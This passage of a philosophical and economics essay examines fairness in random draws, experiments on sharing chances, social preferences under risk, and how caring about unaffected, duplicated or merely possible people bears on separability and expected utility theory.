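Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, described a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving it to one of them. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then asks for another, reminding her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, as she is about to do. The mother refuses, because he has already had his chance.

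The son's argument assumes that, after the coin has landed, his mother should judge her choice as if the toss had never taken place. Economists call this assumption consequentialism. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply that consequentialism is essentially separability applied over time, so it begs the question against anyone who rejects separability. The paper finds this reply compelling.

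The mother assumes that a chance to win still counts after it has been lost. If it stopped counting when the coin landed, she would have the same reason to toss again as she had to toss the first time, and she would never hand over the treat. If she gave only her son another toss when he lost, his overall chance would be 3/4 with a second toss and 7/8 with a third, so his request is unfair to his sister when judged from before the first toss.

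We can express the mother's view by redescribing the outcomes. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to her if it is given after a fair draw and 0.8 if it is given outright, whichever child gets it.

| | Give the treat now | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| After the daughter has won a fair toss | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |

The mother therefore tosses once and has no reason to toss again. Any small drawback, such as the effort or her daughter's protests, is enough to stop her. But with these utilities she is indifferent to a second toss, while the mother in the story thinks it would be wrong.

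To capture that, the outcome has to include each child's chance of getting the treat. Suppose the treat is worth 0.8 + 0.8p(1 − p) when the son's overall chance was p. This is 1 if p is 1/2 and 0.8 if p is 0 or 1. A policy of giving him a second toss whenever he loses raises p to 3/4 and lowers the value to 0.95, so she now has a positive reason to refuse him the second toss.

Her preferences fit ordinary expected utility theory over these fuller outcomes, and the distinction between the outcomes seems to pass Broome's test, since fairness between one's children is worth caring about. But this again raises the problem of lotteries that cannot exist. Before the toss, no lottery can guarantee that the daughter gets the treat after a fair draw, because a fair draw must give her brother a chance of getting it. After the coin has landed, the mother can bring about that outcome, so she can actually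 face the comparison in the second row of the table.

### What the loser gets from a draw

A fair draw usually gives the loser a real chance, follows a procedure meant to be fair, and lets the loser know that he had a chance. An observer who prefers the draw could care about any of these. Some variations on the kidney case separate them.

| What the surgeon does | Bob had a real chance | The procedure was meant to be fair | Bob believes he had a chance |
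|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin and never tells the patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tosses a coin that, unknown to anyone, has two heads, with heads for Ann | No | Yes | Yes |
| Picks Ann and tells Bob there was a toss | No | No | Yes |
| Means to pick Ann, but a muddle in the files leaves it to luck which patient is called; nobody finds out | Yes | No | No |

Bradley and Stefánsson favour the real chance. On their account, Bob had a chance if some random event could have turned out in a way that let him live. The two-headed coin gave him no chance if the toss was the only random event. But if the surgeon assigned heads to Ann on a whim, the surgeon could as easily have assigned it to Bob, and he would have lived. Whether Bob had a chance therefore depends on whether events before the toss, such as the surgeon's choice, are counted.

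If the observer cares only about what Bob believes, her utility is belief-dependent, and a convincing lie about the toss is as good as a toss. That conclusion seems wrong to most people who favour the draw, although caring about beliefs would explain why hospitals and schools hold their draws in public. Draws also have the practical benefit of preventing bribery and favouritism. An observer who favours them only for this reason can describe outcomes by who gets the kidney and how corruption affects the hospital, with no further change to expected utility. We can identify such an observer by asking whether she would still toss the coin if she were sure of her own impartiality.

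The answer also affects whether the fuller outcomes can be certain. "Ann gets the kidney after Bob had a real chance" cannot be certain in advance, but "Ann gets the kidney after an honest toss" can, because the honest surgeon with the two-headed coin is certain to produce it. An observer who cares about the procedure therefore avoids some of the impossible lotteries that arise for an observer who cares about the chance itself.

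### Experiments on giving chances away

In a dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides something between himself and a passive recipient. Economists have adapted the game to test whether people who share money also share chances.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *'Give me a chance!'*, ran one such experiment in Amsterdam with 128 subjects. Half of the roles were for recipients. In each of nine rounds, each dictator divided ten tokens with a new recipient. In some rounds, a token was worth a tenth of a prize. In others, it was worth a 10% chance of the whole prize. Some of these chance rounds used a single die to decide which of the two players won, while others used a separate die for each player, so both could win or both could lose. The prize was €20 for each player in three of the nine rounds. In the other six, it was €10 for one player and €30 for the other.

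The game with one die is more informative because one player is sure to win everything. A dictator who cares only about results, and would rather win than see the recipient win, should keep all ten tokens, since each token she passes lowers her chance of winning. If she cares only about chances, she should give the same number of tokens whether there is one die or two.

Neither prediction held. About half of the dictators kept everything throughout. Among the 35 who gave at least one token in the rounds without dice, the average gift with €20 prizes was as follows.

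| What a token gives | Average gift out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the prize | 2.43 |
| A 10% chance, with separate dice | 1.98 |
| A 10% chance, with one winner | 1.34 |

The comparison with the top row is a little unfair, because Krawczyk and Le Lec picked these 35 people for having given something in rounds of that kind. That selection does not affect the comparison between the two games with dice, where the difference was borderline statistically significant. With unequal prizes the pattern was less clear. When they sorted the 35 individually, 32% fitted only a concern for chances, 15% fitted only a concern for results, 25% fitted both, and 28% fitted neither.

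Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, report a similar experiment at the University of Maryland, with 76 dictators and 76 recipients. In each of six tasks, each dictator divided 100 tokens worth $10 in total. In five of the tasks, a token was worth the same on average to whoever held it, so a dictator who compared only average payoffs would give the same amount in all five.

| Dictator's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Average gift out of 100 | Gave nothing |
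|---|---|---|---|
| Sure money | Sure money | 21.08 | 50% |
| Sure money | 1% chance of $10 per token | 15.57 | 49% |
| Sure money | 2% chance of $5 per token | 15.44 | 39% |
| Chance of $10, one winner | Chance of $10, one winner | 18.24 | 57% |
| Chance of $10, separate draws | Chance of $10, separate draws | 16.30 | 54% |

When only one person could win, 33 of the 76 dictators gave the recipient some chance, and 12 of those gave exactly half. Concern for results alone cannot explain this. Recipients predicted the dictators' choices in this task fairly accurately, as 58% expected to get nothing and 57% of dictators gave nothing. In the other three tasks with lotteries in the table, recipients expected 21 to 24 tokens on average, well above what the dictators gave. In the sixth task, dictators could change only who bore the risk, not anyone's average payoff. Those who had been more generous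 with sure money tended to divide the risk more equally.

Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about both chances and results, because gifts fell when only the recipient faced risk. In a 2016 comment, Krawczyk and Le Lec accept that both probably matter but doubt that this experiment shows it. Gifts in the one-winner task were not significantly smaller than gifts of sure money. Gifts may have fallen in the second and third tasks because people dislike risk. A 1% chance of $10 may be worth less than ten cents to the recipient, which makes it less worthwhile to give.

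The lotteries also let dictators hide how generous they had been, because recipients learnt only what they had earned. A recipient who got $4 in sure money could tell how much the dictator had given, but one who lost a lottery could not. In the third task, giving 50 tokens guaranteed both players $5, the same result as giving 50 when dividing sure money. Yet only nine dictators gave 50 in the third task, compared with 17 when dividing sure money. Krawczyk and Le Lec suspect that some people give half only when giving less would look selfish.

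In their own experiment, they told recipients what the dictator had decided in the round that counted. Dictators therefore could not hide their choice, but they had a reason to pass a token or two for the sake of appearances. The two designs have opposite weaknesses, and in both a substantial minority gave away chances of a prize that only one player could win. Concern for the recipient's opinion was therefore probably not the only reason, though dictators may also have wanted to think well of themselves.

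### Equal chances and equal results

Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, prove that even a slight concern for other people's chances conflicts with independence. Suppose an agent and her neighbour receive money, with her share listed first. Without any lottery, she finds (8, 5) at least as good as (7, 7). Now suppose a coin is tossed, and on heads she gets 1,000 and he gets nothing. She may prefer (7, 7) on tails, because the toss already favours her heavily. But both options have the same result on heads, so independence requires her to find (8, 5) at least as good on tails too.

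The proof needs independence only for fair coin tosses, so it also applies to the versions of prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility) that leave a probability of one half undistorted. As before, one can avoid the proof's conclusion by redescribing the outcomes, treating "(7, 7), when heads would have brought (1,000, 0)" as a separate outcome.

An agent may also care about equality of results. Suppose one coin toss pays two people 1 each on heads and nothing on tails, while another pays one of them 1 on heads and the other 1 on tails. Each person has an even chance of 1 in both tosses, but an agent who dislikes unequal results prefers the first, because both people always get the same amount.

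Fudenberg and Levine show that such a person cannot judge her own gambles separately from what happens to others. Suppose her neighbour wins on tails. Since she likes shared fates, she would rather win on tails than on heads. If this preference did not depend on when he wins, she would still rather win on tails when he wins on heads, which would give them the opposite fates she dislikes. The contradiction requires only that her preferences are transitive and that she doesn't care about heads and tails as such.

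So whether she prefers an even chance of $100 to a sure $40 depends on whether her neighbour wins in the same states as she does, even though her choice doesn't affect his winnings. Her preferences are not separable across people, but they can still satisfy independence, as with the agent who looked to the worst-off person.

### Mixing the two

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two concerns in one formula. He starts from a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 for sure payoffs, x for the agent and y for the other person:

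U(x, y) = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures envy when the other person has more, and β measures guilt when he has less. There are two simple ways to extend this function to lotteries. Applying U to each result and averaging penalises unequal results. Averaging the payoffs first and then applying U penalises unequal chances. Saito gives the second a weight of δ, between 0 and 1:

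value = δ × U(average payoffs) + (1 − δ) × average of U(payoffs)

In his example, a man finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl, and his brother would love to go too. The man can use the ticket secretly and feel guilty, or tell his brother and toss a coin for it. Let the ticket be worth 1, with α = 1 and β = 0.6. Going secretly is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, whatever δ is.

| | δ = 0 (results only) | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 (chances only) |
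|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go secretly | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Toss a coin | −0.30 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

He tosses the coin if δ is greater than (1 + α − β)/(α + β), which is 0.875 here. If α were 2, the threshold would be about 0.92, because losing the toss would hurt him more. If β is below 0.5, he never tosses.

Saito derives the formula from axioms that keep part of independence. Mixing the same lottery into two options must not change the agent's preference between them if that lottery gives everyone an equal payoff for certain, since the mixing cannot change who is ahead. The agent must also rank one lottery at least as high as another if it is at least as good in both its average payoffs and its results. Full independence fails whenever δ is above 0 and the agent feels envy or guilt. Whenever δ is below 1, such an agent's attitude to his own gambles depends on in which outcomes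 the other person wins, as Fudenberg and Levine's theorem requires.

The formula explains why some people share chances equally. Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 people could keep one euro, give it to the Red Cross, or let an even lottery decide. A quarter chose the lottery. But if envy is stronger than guilt, the formula implies that a dictator who can choose any probability either keeps the whole chance or gives exactly half. Of the 33 people in Maryland who gave up some chance when there was one winner, about 15 gave less than half and about six gave more. A formula with curves instead of straight lines might fit their choices better.

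Another question is whether the other person's chance matters by itself or only in comparison with one's own. Saito criticises a theory by Borah in which only the other person's chance counts. For example, a man could toss a coin with his brother for one ticket, or he could keep a ticket and toss a coin to decide whether his brother gets a second one. Under Borah's theory the first option is no fairer than the second, because the brother has an even chance of a ticket in both. In Saito's view, only the first option gives the brothers equal opportunities.

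Brock and colleagues write preferences of this kind as the average of a utility that depends on what each person gets and what each could have expected to get. Saito's formula is therefore an ordinary average of utilities once the outcome includes expected shares. This does not determine when to calculate those shares. If the man with the ticket recalculates them after each toss, he is in the position the son wanted his mother to be in, and with δ = 0.9 he will want to toss again whether he has won or lost.

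Counting chances from the start keeps the mother from tossing again, but the man with the ticket would still want a second toss if he lost the first. After a loss, letting his brother have the ticket is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35 to him. Insisting on a second toss raises his overall chance to 3/4, which lowers U(average payoffs) from 0.5 to 0.45, so the second toss is worth 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.375. Yet before the first toss, he valued a single toss at 0.42 and a plan to toss again after a loss at 0.41, because the plan would also have made a win on the first toss less fair. The mother has no such conflict because she does not mind which child wins, whereas the man wants to go to the game himself.

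## Caring about people who cannot be affected

The mother with the treat could decide how her children fared, but an agent can also care about people it cannot affect. We cannot affect the ancient Egyptians, although they can still affect us through what they built and wrote. We also cannot affect people in a galaxy so far away that no signal from here will ever reach it. If the galaxy is far enough away, they cannot affect us either, and we are causally disconnected from them. A large enough universe may also contain exact copies of everyone on Earth, and on one interpretation of quantum mechanics there are branches of the world in which each of us lives on with different luck.

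An agent can care about people it cannot affect without changing its choices. If it adds up everyone's welfare, those people contribute the same amount to every option, which cancels out when the options are compared. Their welfare affects a choice only if it changes how the agent ranks its options, as it can for an average utilitarian.

### The average of everyone who ever lives

Suppose ten people live here at welfare level 8, and an agent can bring ten more into existence at level 5 without affecting anyone else.

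| People elsewhere | Average if the agent does nothing | Average if it adds the ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 6.50 |
| 990 at level 3 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| 990 at level 7 | 7.01 | 6.99 |

New people at level 5 raise the average if it is below 5 and lower it if it is above 5. An average utilitarian therefore adds them if the distant people live at level 3 and refuses if they live at level 7. A total utilitarian always adds them, because they raise the total by 50.

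The average utilitarian violates separability across people because its ranking depends on 990 people whom neither option affects. But like the agent who looked to the worst-off person, it can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It does so if it ranks lotteries over whole worlds by their expected average.

### Buying news about places out of reach

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the 990 distant people all live at level 3 and that they all live at level 7. It ranks uncertain options by expected average welfare, which Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, regard as the natural default. Adding the ten people would raise the average by 0.0193 if the distant people live at level 3 and lower it by 0.0199 if they live at level 7, so the agent narrowly prefers to do nothing.

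An astronomer now offers to find out how the distant people live, but the ten people here would share a loss of welfare as a result. Knowing the answer would let the agent add the newcomers only if they would raise the average. For this, the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.97 units of welfare per person, or about 12% of what the ten people have. A total utilitarian would accept no loss, because no answer could change its choice.

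The money does nothing for the distant people, and they never learn that anyone asked about them. The average utilitarian pays only because the answer guides a local decision, unlike the agents who seek or avoid news because of how it feels to know.

Anyone who can send credible news can influence what this agent does. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, average utilitarians live in the Milky Way and total utilitarians live in the Andromeda galaxy, and the two groups can exchange only messages. The Andromedans want the Milky Way to maximise its total welfare. They create an enormous number of small animals with short, bland lives close to level 0, and send proof. Average welfare in the universe falls to nearly 0, so almost any life worth living now raises it, and the average utilitarians begin to act like total utilitarians.

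It would not take many animals to do this in the example above. With 990 distant people at level 7, the agent refuses to add the ten newcomers. If someone far away creates 403 beings at level 0, the average falls from 7.01 to just below 5, and the agent then adds the newcomers. The fall in the average is also a loss by the agent's own standards.

This is not a money pump, because the agent makes no trades and only responds correctly to a change that somebody else made. Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this weakness a strong reason to reject such views, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way. However, agents with separable values cannot be exploited in this way.

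### The objection from ancient Egypt

On the average view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well people lived under the pharaohs. Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984 both treated this as an objection to the view. Wilkinson writes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that matters of Egyptology seem obviously irrelevant to decisions made today. The ancient Egyptians were a small share of everyone who has ever lived, so their effect on the average is small, but the critics think their welfare should not count towards this decision at all.

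The objection relies on separability, which Wilkinson states for whole outcomes: adding the same further events to two outcomes must not change how they rank. Suppose also that only welfare matters, that it doesn't matter who has it, that a world with a single person is better the better off that person is, and that the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. Then the value of a world is a sum of separate contributions, one from each person. Separability rules out the average view and many views on which inequality is bad in itself.

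One reply is that some facts about the dead do seem relevant. If people are better off when their desires are satisfied, then whether to light a candle in a Roman general's tomb may depend on whether he wanted candles there. Wilkinson mentions this case as one that raises the same issue. But it gives the average utilitarian little help, because if the candle satisfies the general's desire, it makes his life go better, and so the choice affects him.

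A defender of the average view could instead count only people whom the agent might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that the view then loses much of its appeal. If an act would make the world better, that is a straightforward reason to do it, but it is much harder to see why anyone should favour an act that raises the average among future people while making the world as a whole worse.

The restriction may not remove the problem, because most choices leave much of the future as it would have been. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹² wild mammals will live in the next century. A typical choice might change which of these animals are born, but it would hardly change how many live at each level of welfare. The average utilitarian would then need to know how well wild animals will live, instead of how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

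The objection also applies to some agents who reject the average view. Suppose a cautious agent values a total welfare of W at √W. It can add 40 units for certain or take an even chance of adding 100. If nobody else exists, the sure thing is worth √40, or about 6.32, and the gamble is worth 5. If the Egyptians had 10,000 units between them, the sure thing is worth about 100.20 and the gamble about 100.25. The agent is therefore more willing to take risks when the Egyptians did well. When there is no risk, it ranks worlds by their total welfare, so those rankings are separable, but its rankings of gambles are not.

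An agent could avoid this by maximising the expected total, as long as that total is finite. But Wilkinson reports a proof by Jeffrey Russell that no agent can apply separability to every gamble without giving up stochastic dominance, which is even harder to deny. Stochastic dominance combines Allais's rule against passing up a better chance of a prize with the requirement that two options be equally good if they give the same chances of equally good results.

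The proof uses the St Petersburg game, which yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without limit. Let H be a gamble that yields this game if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and let T be the same gamble with the sides swapped. H and T are equally good by stochastic dominance. Now suppose the same coin has settled how a distant region fares, and the region's prospects are also H.

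| Total value | Distant region plus H here | Distant region plus T here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | – |
| 2 | – | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Each larger power of 2 | Same chance | Same chance |

T is now better than H, because half the time it brings the total to 2 instead of 0, and otherwise the chances are identical. So a region that the agent cannot affect has changed the ranking of two local gambles. This argument applies only to an agent who values such an unlimited game above every finite amount. Wilkinson separately argues that separability and stochastic dominance, together with transitivity, commit an agent to valuing large, improbable prizes in this way. Separability and stochastic dominance are therefore incompatible.

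This shows that the principle behind the Egypt objection must have exceptions, however obvious it seems, though Wilkinson thinks a more careful version can avoid Russell's result. Few real decisions resemble the St Petersburg game, so the argument does not show that the average view is right about whether to have a child.

### When most people are out of reach

If the unaffected population is large enough, the average utilitarian's choices become predictable. Tarsney and Thomas prove that they approach those of critical-level utilitarianism, the view that adding a person makes the world better only if that person's welfare is above some fixed level c. Its value for a population X is

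V(X) = total welfare of X − c × |X|,

where |X| is the number of people in X. In the theorem, c is the average welfare of the unaffected population, Z. A little algebra shows why. The average of X and Z together is

c + V(X) / (|X| + |Z|).

As Z grows, the denominator becomes nearly the same for every option, so the option with the largest V also has the largest average. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), the average view is certain to prefer X once

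|Z| > [|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)].

In the example with distant people at level 3, V is 70 if the agent adds the newcomers and 50 if it does not. The threshold is therefore (20 × 50 − 10 × 70)/20 = 15 distant people. With 15, the average is 5 either way, and with 16 the agent adds the newcomers.

The theorem assumes that every population is finite and that the average of Z stays fixed as Z grows. How large Z must be depends on the options. When critical-level utilitarianism ranks two options equally, the average view may still prefer one of them. The theorem also covers how much better one option is than another, so for a large enough Z the two views agree about gambles with finitely many possible outcomes as well.

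A fairly small unaffected population can sometimes reverse a choice. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at level 1, and an agent who can either raise them all to level 2 or create some number of new people at level 1.5. If nobody else exists, helping the ten billion is better on the average view, however many people the agent could create. But if there are also four billion unaffected people at level 0, helping the ten billion brings the average to about 1.43, while creating enough new people brings it close to 1.5.

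The actual unaffected population is probably much larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ living humans. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the figure to about 10¹³. The universe also appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, most are out of reach.

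How well these beings live is much less certain. Tarsney and Thomas expect average welfare to be close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if most of them are small animals that die young. An average utilitarian would then behave almost like a total utilitarian. If most of them belong to advanced civilisations elsewhere, the average could be almost anything.

The difference matters most when a choice affects the size of the future population. Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. They assume that the present generation has 10¹⁰ people at welfare level 1, that the future people would live at level 2, that the unaffected population has an average welfare of 0, and that the risk is 50%. For a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, their figures imply roughly these sacrifices.

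| Size of unaffected population | Sacrifice per living person on the average view |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

Critical-level utilitarianism gives 0.02 in all three cases. An average utilitarian who ignored the unaffected population would, by their own standards, underestimate the right sacrifice by a factor of up to ten million.

Other views that violate separability give similar results. Views on which each additional life matters less as the population grows also approach critical-level utilitarianism. Many egalitarian views come to resemble a view that gives extra weight to the badly off but counts each person's welfare separately. An exception is a view that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. On this view, with enough people elsewhere at level 100, it is better to have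 two people at level 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000.

The results also give critics of the average view a new objection. With 990 distant people at level 7, adding one person at level −5 lowers the average from 7.01 to 6.998, while adding ten people at level 5 lowers it to 6.990. On the average view, it is therefore better to create one miserable person than ten people with good lives. Tarsney and Thomas find this kind of conclusion very hard to accept, although they do not offer their results mainly as an argument against the view.

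### A hundred identical worlds

Some of the people we cannot affect might be exactly like us. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines that everyone on Earth lives in a computer simulation, and that 100 identical copies of the simulation are running in different places. The copies never communicate, but they stay identical because they run the same program from the same starting point. The organisation that maintains them is running out of money. It can either keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

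On average, one copy survives either way, so a utilitarian who counts every copy fully is indifferent. Dai preferred to keep one copy for certain and expected most people to agree. On this view, extra copies add little as long as one survives.

Let v(n) be the value of n identical copies, with v(0) = 0. Preferring the single copy requires only that v(1) be greater than 0.01 × v(100), so the preference doesn't show that the extra copies are worthless. The 99 extra copies could together be worth 98 times as much as the first, and the sure copy would still be the better choice. Some people who replied to Dai's post explained their preference as ordinary dislike of risk, but another pointed out that this only restates the problem. In expected utility theory, disliking risks to the number of copies means that each additional copy is worth less than the one before.

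One reply asked what would happen if somebody else were running 50 more copies that are certain to survive. The table shows how much better keeping one copy is than gambling, for three possible forms of v.

| Value of n copies | No other copies | 50 safe copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0 | 0 |
| √n | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 1 if any exist, otherwise 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

Unless every copy counts fully, the importance of the choice depends on copies it does not affect. In the last row, the 50 safe copies remove any reason to care about the choice, and they would also remove any reason to object if the organisation shut down all 100 copies and spent the money on a party. The person who raised the case thought this went too far, and concluded that being indifferent between the original two options is counterintuitive but not wrong.

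The difficulty is worse in a universe large enough to contain every possible life many times over. If duplicates add nothing, nobody in such a universe can do any good by making someone happy, because an identical happy person already exists elsewhere. Dai replied to a related argument by Hal Finney that the intuition about copies applies only when they are fairly close together. But it is hard to see why distance should matter if the copies never interact.

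Extra copies seem to matter more when they are in pain. One of the replies cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who finds it implausible that torturing a person is any less wrong because an exact copy of her exists somewhere in the same state. Someone could accept this and still prefer to keep one copy for certain. Dai's choice may appeal to people because it prevents the end of a whole world's history, which is a loss beyond what happens to each inhabitant.

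An agent who discounts duplicates must decide how different copies have to be before each one counts fully. If the slightest change is enough, a trivial difference becomes enormously important. Counting copies in proportion to how much they differ implies that ordinary people, who are quite similar, matter less than eccentrics. One reply is to let a copy's value grow with its difference from the others, but only up to a level of difference that all ordinary people exceed. This avoids both problems, but it has little support beyond fitting the intuitions it was designed to fit.

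Someone who replied thirteen years later preferred the gamble. This person thought it was worse to shut down 99 copies for certain than to risk all 100, and nobler for the copies, who would all make the same choice, to live or die together. This preference resembles the taste for shared fates that Fudenberg and Levine discuss. The reply shows that an agent can care about how survival is distributed among the copies as well as how many survive.

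### Goods spread over branches

Dai notes that the same reasoning seems to apply to other branches of a quantum world. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results produces all of them, each in its own branch, with a weight equal to the probability that quantum mechanics ordinarily assigns to that result. Once the branches separate, people in one cannot in practice affect people in another. If only the survival of some copy mattered, a man would lose little by arranging to survive only in the branches where his lottery ticket wins. Almost nobody accepts this conclusion, so most people who discount copies do not discount branches in the same way.

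Branches also blur the distinction between the two kinds of separability. Samuelson's defence of separability across states relied on a coin not landing both heads and tails, but under the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin does both. A bet on it divides prizes between two people who will both exist, so it raises questions of distribution as well as risk.

The philosopher Huw Price made this objection in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2010). He argued that if all the branches are real, an agent may care how goods are spread over them, just as it may care how goods are spread over people in a single world. Such an agent might refuse to let a few of its successors become rich while the rest have nothing, even if the weighted average is high.

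In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), David Wallace gives axioms that rule out such preferences. He proves that an agent who satisfies them must maximise expected utility, with branch weights in place of probabilities. The axioms require a complete and transitive ranking of acts, as well as the following conditions.

- State supervenience: the agent's preferences depend only on the physical state in which each act leaves its own branch.
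- Branching indifference: the agent does not mind further branching that leaves every successor with the same reward.
- Diachronic consistency: if the agent's later selves in every branch find one plan at least as good as another, the agent must find it at least as good now.

Branching indifference rules out an agent who counts branches instead of using their weights. Suppose two branches have equal weight, and the successor in one gets $100 while the other gets nothing. Counting branches gives an average of $50. If the successor with $100 then makes an irrelevant measurement that splits her branch into three, three of the four branches contain $100 and the average becomes $75, although nobody is any richer. Wallace also argues that the number of branches is not well defined.

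The argument against Price's agent relies mainly on diachronic consistency. Suppose that Machina's mother uses a quantum coin. She can give the treat to her daughter in both branches, or to her daughter on heads and her son on tails. Under both plans, her daughter gets the treat on heads. On tails, a mother who looks only at her own branch does not mind which child gets the treat. Diachronic consistency therefore requires her to be indifferent between the plans before the toss. Price's agent is not indifferent, because only the second plan gives each child a treat in some branch.

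Wallace defends this axiom on practical grounds. Branching happens all the time, so an agent whose later selves regularly rejected its plans could hardly carry out any plan that takes time. This defence works against a mother who cares about every branch before the toss and only her own afterwards. But if she still cares about the heads branch after finding herself on tails, her later self agrees with her earlier one. She knows that her daughter has the treat in the heads branch, so she gives it to her son in the tails branch, as she planned.

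To exclude this mother, Wallace must also assume that later selves judge acts by their own branch alone, which his theory expresses as state supervenience. Like the Egypt objection, this assumption requires people to disregard a place they can no longer affect. Someone who accepts it has a good argument for treating branches like the states in an ordinary lottery, but someone who rejects it can describe the entire branching world as a single outcome. The quantum toss is then not a lottery, because its result is certain, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not limit how the agent values it.

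### Whether the dependence is an inconsistency

We can test such an agent by describing each outcome as a whole world and checking whether the agent's preferences between lotteries over those worlds satisfy the axioms. We can then vary the lives of the people it cannot affect while keeping its local options the same. If the axioms hold but the agent ranks those options differently, it is consistent but violates separability across people. This is true of average utilitarians and of people who discount identical copies.

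The remaining disagreement is about what matters, and the axioms do not settle it. Some dependence on things out of reach seems reasonable. A librarian may think it more urgent to save a manuscript if it is the last copy than if another survives in a sealed vault that nobody will ever open. Similarly, one could care more about humanity's survival if there is no other intelligent life. It is harder to treat an ordinary person's happiness this way. A new person at level 5 has an equally good life whether strangers in another galaxy live at level 3 or level 7, and those who press the Egypt objection think her life should count equally in both cases. The average utilitarian can reply that how good a life is for the person living it does not determine how much it improves the world.

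An agent who accepts the Egypt objection may even become less consistent. Tarsney and Thomas describe two officials who both maximise average welfare but count only people in their own future. The earlier official must create one person, either at welfare level 0 now or at level −1 in the next generation. The later official will then add either three people at level 5 or one person at level 6 to the next generation.

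If the earlier official creates the person at level 0, that person will be dead when the later official chooses. The later official will then count only the next generation and prefer one person at 6 to three at 5. The earlier official counts everyone from the start, and so foresees an average of 3. If the earlier official instead creates the person at level −1, the later official will add three people at 5 to offset the −1, and the average will be 3.5. The earlier official therefore chooses −1. But both officials would rank one person at 0 followed by three at 5 above this outcome, since the average would be 3.75 for the earlier official and 5 for the later one.

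If the two officials are the same person at different times, she cannot keep to the plan she prefers, even though she has learnt nothing unexpected. This happens because she stops counting people when they die. If she had kept counting the person at level 0, she would have added three people at level 5, as she had wanted.

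## Caring about people who might never exist

The people in a distant galaxy live whatever the agent does, but other people will live only if the agent makes a particular choice or a coin lands heads. Someone who never exists can enter a utility function in three ways. A couple deciding whether to have a child may count the happiness the child would have. A couple who tried for a child and failed may count the child they would have had with better luck. A doctor who thinks a patient in constant pain would be better off never having been born is comparing an actual life with non-existence. That comparison gives non-existence a welfare level, usually zero, although many philosophers doubt that someone who never lives has any welfare level.

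Caring about people who might never exist is harder than caring about people out of reach. People out of reach are the same under every option, so the agent can measure all its options on one scale. A choice that decides who exists may also decide whose welfare counts, and the scale can then change with the option the agent chooses.

### Person-affecting views and actualism

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Drawing on the second half of this slogan, Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* defines person-affecting views as those that, all else equal, permit but do not require creating people who would have good lives.

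In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, EJT (2024) gives the usual case for such views, which is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than not existing. It follows that adding a happy person does not make the world better, but also that adding a miserable person does not make it worse, which few people believe. Most defenders therefore accept an asymmetry, on which we ought not to create bad lives but need not create good ones.

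Actualism is a related view, on which only the interests of people who actually exist or will exist count. Suppose an agent can slightly benefit Alice by creating Bob, who would have a miserable life.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do not create Bob | 1 | – |
| Create Bob | 2 | −8 |

If the agent is not going to create Bob, only Alice counts, and creating him would be better by 1. If the agent is going to create him, both count, and the total is −6, compared with 1 if it doesn't. So whichever option the agent takes, it should have taken the other. No single utility function over the two outcomes can give this result, because their ranking depends on which one happens.

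An actualist could instead judge each option by the people who would exist if the agent took it. The options above are then worth 1 and −6, whichever one the agent takes. In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) sets this version aside because it violates compelling principles about how obligations fit together.

### Selling Alice's existence

Anyone who takes Narveson's slogan literally faces a simpler problem. Suppose someone offers the agent three trades before Alice could be born.

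| Trade | Why the agent accepts | Money so far |
|---|---|---|
| Receive $0.01, and Alice will exist and be slightly happy | It is neutral about creating her, so the cent decides | +$0.01 |
| Pay $1, and Alice will be very happy instead | It prefers to make her happier | −$0.99 |
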